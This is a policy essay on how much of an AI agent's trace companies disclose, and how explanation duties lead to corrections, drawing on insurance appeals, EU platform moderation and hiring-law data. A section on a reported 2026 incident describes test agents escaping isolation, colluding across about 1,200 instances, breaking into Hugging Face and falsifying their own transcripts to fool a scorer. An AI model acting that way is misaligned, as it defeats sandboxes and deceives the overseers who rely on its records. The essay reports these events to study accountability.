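Companies have some good reasons for not showing everyone the whole trace, and the one they raise most readily is trade secrecy. An agent's instructions may represent months of work, and competitors would like to read them. German industry complained at the April hearing that the draft law protected such secrets too weakly, and parliament responded with a procedure that lets a court-appointed expert examine source code or training data. At first, only the other side's lawyers see the results. The procedure is slow and expensive, but it lets someone outside the company examine the evidence before a court decides how much of it to use.

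Secrecy is a poor excuse in Petrov's case, because the insurer can't plausibly claim that its failure to open a PDF is valuable know-how. The same is true of most of what an affected person needs, such as which documents the agent opened, what other companies told it and which rule it applied. If a company claims secrecy in response to a GDPR request, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an authority or court to weigh the claim.

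Security is a stronger reason to withhold parts of a trace. A trace may contain passwords or the addresses of internal systems, which nobody outside the company needs. It may also show how the insurer looks for fraud. If customers learned that the agent never checks claims below 500 euros, the insurer could expect more false claims just under that amount. Under the AI Act, the police can similarly leave out sensitive operational data when they report a serious incident to a provider. But "security" can be interpreted broadly, so a company should have to name the risk that a particular entry creates.

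Other people's personal data raise a different problem, because the company may have a duty to protect that data. Suppose the insurer's agent had compared Petrov's photographs with those from three earlier claims. Her trace would then include pictures of three strangers' kitchens, perhaps with their names. Raza and colleagues suggest disclosing only selected parts of a trace when privacy or security requires it, especially for the agent's memory and tool calls. But readers are most likely to find mistakes in the memory and tool calls. The insurer should remove the names and addresses, but still disclose that the agent relied on three earlier claims and briefly describe each one.

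Removing a name changes the hash of the document, so Petrov could no longer check the edited trace against the original signature. Hashing each entry separately and signing the list of hashes solves this. Petrov would then receive the entries she may read and only the hashes of the rest. She could verify the entries she received and count those the insurer had withheld. Short entries such as names need a random number added before hashing, because otherwise she could guess a name and check whether its hash matched.

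### Who decides what each reader sees

Raza and colleagues propose tiered access based on what each class of reader needs, but someone has to judge those needs. If the insurer alone judges them, it can decide that Petrov needs only one sentence. Under existing law, someone else often makes that decision.

| Reader | Suitable access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Full trace of the claims she handles | Insurer |
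| Petrov | Plain explanation, with the documents opened and not opened | Insurer first; where the GDPR applies, an authority or court if it claims secrecy |
| Petrov's lawyer or a court's expert | Relevant evidence, including secrets under safeguards | Court |
| Regulator | Any trace, in a form it can search | The law that sets its powers |
| Auditor hired by the insurer | Full traces of a sample the auditor picks | Insurer, through the contract |

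The second row is the hardest to get right, because Petrov has no lawyer at that stage and the insurer makes the first decision. Requiring the insurer to attach a list of everything it withheld, with a reason for each item, would help. An item such as "Two entries removed, internal passwords" would probably satisfy her, and from "Assessment firm's records, not in our possession" she would know which company to ask next.

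## Whether explanation duties lead to corrections and penalties

Suppose Dana Petrov's insurer sends her a letter admitting that its agent couldn't open her plumber's report. She still has to resend the report, and the insurer still has to change its decision. There is little evidence yet on how often either happens with AI agents. But companies in other fields have long had to give reasons for refusals, and some must also report how many people objected and how many of them won.

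### American health-insurance denials

Health insurers in the United States generally have to tell patients in writing why they denied a claim and how to appeal. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses figures that insurers reported for plans people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, a federal website. In 2024 insurers denied 19% of claims for care within their networks, about 85 million. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, about one in 320. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its counts give 63%. By those counts, insurers reversed about 97,000 denials on appeal, or about one in 875 of all denials.

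This is a little less bleak than it looks, because the 85 million denied claims leave out many mistakes that somebody fixed without an appeal. If a doctor's office corrects a misspelt name, resubmits the claim and gets paid, the claim no longer counts as denied. But very few patients take a dispute to an outsider: they sent at least 5,881 denials to independent review, about 4% of those that insurers had upheld. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

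People contest far more refusals when they are still waiting for treatment. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within the American public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. They often require prior authorisation, so the insurer must agree before the patient receives care. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million authorisation requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

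These figures show that few people object to a refusal, even when they are given reasons and have a right to appeal. They don't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because there is no comparable group of patients who were refused without reasons.

### From a wrong refusal to a correction

A wrong refusal gets corrected this way only if the person contests it and the company then reverses it:

corrected share of wrong refusals = c × r

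Here c is the share of wrong refusals that people contest, and r is the share of those that the company then reverses. In the earlier example, the insurer refused 120 claims in a year after its agent failed to open a document. Suppose 80 of those refusals were wrong. At the Medicare Advantage rates, about nine of the 80 claimants would object and seven would get their money. At the HealthCare.gov rates, probably nobody would object.

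A good explanation can raise both numbers. Petrov is more likely to object if she knows the agent never read her report, and more likely to win if she knows which document to send. But when few people object, raising c can increase corrections much more than raising r. Raising c from 10% to 20% doubles the number of corrections, while raising r from 80% to 100% increases it by only a quarter.

The published rates aren't really c and r, which weakens the calculation. KFF counts appeals against all denials, right and wrong, because nobody has established which were wrong. The 80.7% reversal rate also doesn't show that insurers wrongly denied about 80% of all 4.1 million requests, because people choose which denials to appeal. Doctors will appeal when the case is strong and not when the patient fails to meet the insurer's conditions, so the appealed denials are probably wrong more often than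 the rest. The opposite can happen too, if the patients with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal.

If every reversal corrected a wrong denial, and insurers reversed every wrong denial that was appealed, then appeals corrected about 380,000 wrong denials. That could be nearly all wrong denials or only a small fraction of them, depending on how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were also wrong.

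| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Share of all wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 80.7%, as among appeals | 11.5% |

The first assumption also gives the appeals too much credit. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. In that case, the insurer's first answer was reasonable given what it had, and the appeal was mainly a second chance to supply the missing documents. The refusal Petrov received was a different kind of error, because she had sent the report the first time.

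Rather than guess how many uncontested refusals are wrong, an insurer could have an independent claims handler review a sample of them. If the handler disagreed with 30 out of 200, the share of wrong refusals among all uncontested ones would probably be between 10% and 20%. Explanation packets would make the review quicker, because the handler would have the evidence and the agent's tool calls in one place. A regulator would learn more about whether appeals were working from this estimate than from the reversal rate.

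### When the case moves on without the patient

Medicare Advantage has an unusual rule that relieves patients of some of the work. If the insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares large insurers in three markets in 2025. Those in Medicare Advantage overturned 67% of appealed denials. In the two markets without automatic review, the figures were 47% for Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% for HealthCare.gov plans. (The 67% doesn't show a fall from 80.7% in 2024, because it covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests.)

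The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that insurers review a denial more carefully when they know an outsider will see it next. That is plausible, but the markets also differ in their patients and in the treatments they cover. Automatic outside review also can't be the whole explanation, because the insurers subject to it differ more from each other than the three markets do. In Medicare Advantage, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials, while Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%.

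Under the rule, patients must still make the first appeal. If Petrov's insurer automatically reviewed every refusal with an unopened document, patients would not have to appeal, and the reviews would reach all 80 wrongly refused claimants instead of seven.

Officials could in principle do something similar with the data they already receive, but KFF found that the federal government hadn't used the HealthCare.gov denial figures to oversee insurers. The figures would also be of limited use to officials because, although insurers have to report why they denied claims, the most common reason they gave was "other", at 36%.

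### A reason for every removed post

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the largest experiment with mass explanations. It requires a social media platform that removes or restricts a post to send the user a "statement of reasons", which identifies the law or rule behind the decision and explains why it applies. Since September 2023 the European Commission has also published these statements, without names, in a database that anyone can search or download.

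*Trading nuance for scale* describes how researchers compared the statements that the platform X submitted to the database with its own transparency reports. In the statements, X claimed to rely entirely on manual moderation, but in the reports it acknowledged using automated tools. Facebook and Instagram had a similar discrepancy, reporting extensive fully automated moderation in one place and none in the other, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). A user who received one of these statements couldn't have discovered the discrepancy, because her statement would have seemed to describe a decision made by a person.

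This is a real but limited success for outside readers. A contradiction between two reports gives a regulator something to ask about, but it doesn't restore anyone's post. The database is much less useful for judging whether a particular removal was right. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which examines what a record must contain for others to check a decision, notes that the format has a field for why the content broke the rule, but platforms fill it with free text. The database must also exclude personal data, so a researcher often can't compare the stated reason with the post.

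Earlier research summarised in *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that social media platforms formally complied with the DSA but omitted many optional details that would have been informative. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues conclude in *Big data, small answers* (2025) that the DSA database falls short of all three of its objectives: transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring the spread of illegal content. Companies will probably treat optional fields in explanation packets for AI agents the same way. For example, if the field for failed tool calls is optional, they may well leave it blank in the packets where it matters most.

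### Who wins against a platform

Users who object to a decision can complain to the platform first. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports the Commission's count of 165 million contested decisions, of which platforms reversed about 30%, or nearly 50 million. That is far more corrections than American health insurers make. The most likely reason is that contesting a removed post can take a minute, while a patient may have to collect medical records. Many of these users may never have read the statement of reasons.

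Some results are also much worse than the average. HateAid, a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse, tested what happens when people report illegal content and the platform leaves it up. Platforms accepted 24% of complaints about these decisions in 2024 and only 7.2% in 2025, according to HateAid findings cited in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question from a member of the European Parliament to the Commission (Arimont, 2026).

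A user can also go to an independent dispute body, usually for free. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the body's decision. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers the year to March 2026 and reports about 10,300 decisions, which took 65 days on average. The body was able to examine the disputed content in 2,907 cases, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. As with the health insurers, the cases come from people who cared enough to complain, so this doesn't mean that platforms get 59% of all decisions wrong.

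In the other 7,378 cases, or 72%, the platform didn't provide the content, so Appeals Centre Europe decided for the user by default. The problem was worst for suspended accounts, where the centre had more than 5,000 eligible disputes and could examine the content in fewer than 150. Some platforms said they couldn't find the post that had led to the suspension, even when the user had supplied everything needed to identify it.

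A default decision works like the rule in the EU's product liability directive under which a court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence, except that a court can make the company pay. A platform that ignores a non-binding default loses little by withholding the post. Appeals Centre Europe hears every week from users who received a decision in their favour but still have no account.

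Another dispute body, the Berlin-based User Rights, tracks what platforms do after its decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, presents its figures for 2025. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that it is needed. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, in many cases because the platform hadn't supplied information. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did so in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta.

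The earlier calculation needs a third factor, the share of favourable rulings that the company carries out. If 10% of people contest a wrong decision, the dispute body agrees with 80% of them and the company complies half the time, then 4% of wrong decisions get corrected. The same law and the same dispute body produced very different results at TikTok and Meta, which suggests that the value of a right to non-binding review depends largely on the company's willingness to comply.

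The most efficient corrections at User Rights came before it ruled. At the start of each case, it sends the user's account of the problem to the platform, which can then reverse its decision. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was about 2% at one platform and more than half at another. In these cases, the useful explanation was the one the user gave the company. Similarly, Petrov's insurer might learn more from one sentence saying she attached a plumber's report than she would learn from the insurer's packet.

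### New York City's hiring law

People can contest a decision only if they know that software helped to make it. New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to ensure that job applicants know. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must notify candidates, have the tools independently audited for race and sex bias every year, and publish a summary of the audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The researchers rightly did not conclude that nearly every employer was breaking the law, because the law leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether their tool is covered. An employer that publishes nothing might not use such a tool, might believe its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't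 tell which.

The city's enforcement agency wasn't much better at telling them apart. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

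Both groups of officials were checking the same companies, so missing information can't explain why one group found so much more than the other. It was part of the agency's difficulty, though. The agency struggled most when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, as reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who don't know about a tool have no reason to complain about it, and an agency that relies on complaints then has nothing to investigate.

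Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency promised to adopt most of the recommendations in response to the state audit. Employers may or may not publish more bias audits as a result.

A rule about agents could easily repeat the mistake. If a company has to produce an explanation packet only for "consequential" runs, and decides for itself which runs those are, a missing packet will be as hard to interpret as a missing bias audit. A better rule would require a one-line public entry for every agent that deals with customers or applicants. If the company considers an agent exempt, the entry would give its reason, which an inspector could then check.

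### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' records. This examination was entirely voluntary and is the most detailed outside reading of such records so far.

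METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the researchers' access to OpenAI. Three researchers spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR was free to describe the general terms of its access. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

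METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its researchers knew that their report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings. A regulator with a legal right to the transcripts would not have faced the same pressure, because its access would not have depended on an invitation.

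About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The transcripts suggested that they were mainly trying to learn how the software that scored them worked, rather than to steal the answers to their test, as one might reasonably have guessed. An engineer would respond differently to those two motives, and couldn't have told them apart using only the list of systems the agents entered.

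Some of the transcripts were unreliable. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to alter them. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent made at least one entry show a different command from the one it ran, though always on a small scale. The hashes and signatures discussed earlier wouldn't catch this, but records held by the systems that received the commands might. The episode also suggests that making an agent's record part of the test it has to pass, as the MEP release gate does, gives an agent that wants to pass a reason to tamper with the record.

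The volume was also a problem, because three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in a few weeks and gave much of the work to AI agents. According to MINT Research's newsletter *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. MINT Research adds that major findings emerged only after OpenAI had supplied more complete data. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, but METR went back once to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and again because its second report had pointed out gaps. An investigator with only one chance to ask would have missed a good deal.

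### What followed the reports

OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day in August. The report acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR didn't see the report before publication or try to confirm it, so the outside assessment doesn't verify OpenAI's description of its repairs.

METR could not impose corrections or penalties, but its findings soon reached people who can. According to METR, its president gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September. In Bovens's terms, METR was the forum that did the reading, and another forum may impose consequences. The European Commission, which asked OpenAI in November about the year's safety incidents, can also impose fines.

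According to The Decoder, METR has also said that investigators in a fuller inquiry should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data to see how often similar incidents had happened before. Most of this access goes well beyond what any explanation packet provides. It would be excessive for a refused insurance claim, but it seems proportionate when hundreds of agents have attacked another company.

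### The Australian Medicare files

Outside readers learned of another incident that summer much more slowly. In June 2026 an AI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not informed until September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October.

The delay matters more than anything a record might have contained, because a government can't ask for the log of an incident it hasn't heard about, however strong its powers. Evidence could also disappear during those three months if the company deletes its logs every sixty days. METR's researchers, by contrast, arrived at OpenAI about two weeks after the end of the period they studied.

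Parliament can question a company in public, and its committees can generally demand documents, whereas METR's visit depended on OpenAI's cooperation. But members of parliament, unlike METR, rarely have the time or training to read an agent's transcripts line by line. A hearing would therefore achieve more if a technical body had read the records first. A duty to report such incidents within days would allow that, and it would help at least as much as a duty to explain them well.

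### Promises made to the British regulator

In October 2026 the UK's ICO announced that ten large AI developers had "made, or committed to make" changes after a two-year supervision programme. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The changes include clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards.

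The ICO announced that the companies had "made, or committed to make" changes, but didn't specify which changes each had already made, so not all ten can be counted as corrected. The result still matters because the ICO is monitoring progress and can follow up on broken commitments. A simple public table listing each commitment, its deadline and whether the ICO had verified it would show which companies had made their changes.

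The programme concerned how developers train their models on personal data, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. The ICO's work on agents is at an earlier stage. It has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, and has asked several developers and their testing partners what risk assessments and safeguards they had in place. Those enquiries were ongoing when it made the announcement.

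Penalties take longer. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 in a case about children's privacy, and TikTok did not agree to pay until September 2026, after withdrawing its appeals. A fine that slow could punish a company for an agent it had long since replaced.

### Which lessons carry over to agents

When reading an explanation led to a result, the reader usually had the underlying material to compare it with. Appeals Centre Europe could judge the removal of a post only when it had the post itself, and METR's most important findings depended on fuller transcripts. This supports giving Petrov's insurer, or an ombudsman, both the plumber's report and the tool calls, and it counts against giving outsiders only summaries, however well written.

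It also helped if someone other than the injured person moved the case along, or if the company had a reason to cooperate. The evidence for this is weaker, since the differences between American insurance markets could have other explanations. The contrast between TikTok and Meta is more persuasive because both faced the same dispute body under the same rules.

Some of the older experience should apply to agents too. People will probably be as slow to contest an agent's refusal as a claims department's, because the letter looks much the same and objecting is just as tiresome. Companies also have similar incentives with or without an agent, because a company that loses an appeal generally pays only what it already owed.

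Other parts transfer badly to agents. A moderator can judge most posts in a few minutes, but an agent's run may involve dozens of steps and several companies' records. When a recruiter's agent passes people over without their knowledge, c is zero for them, however good the explanation would have been. One advantage agents have over a claims department is that software can find a failed step in their logs before anyone objects.
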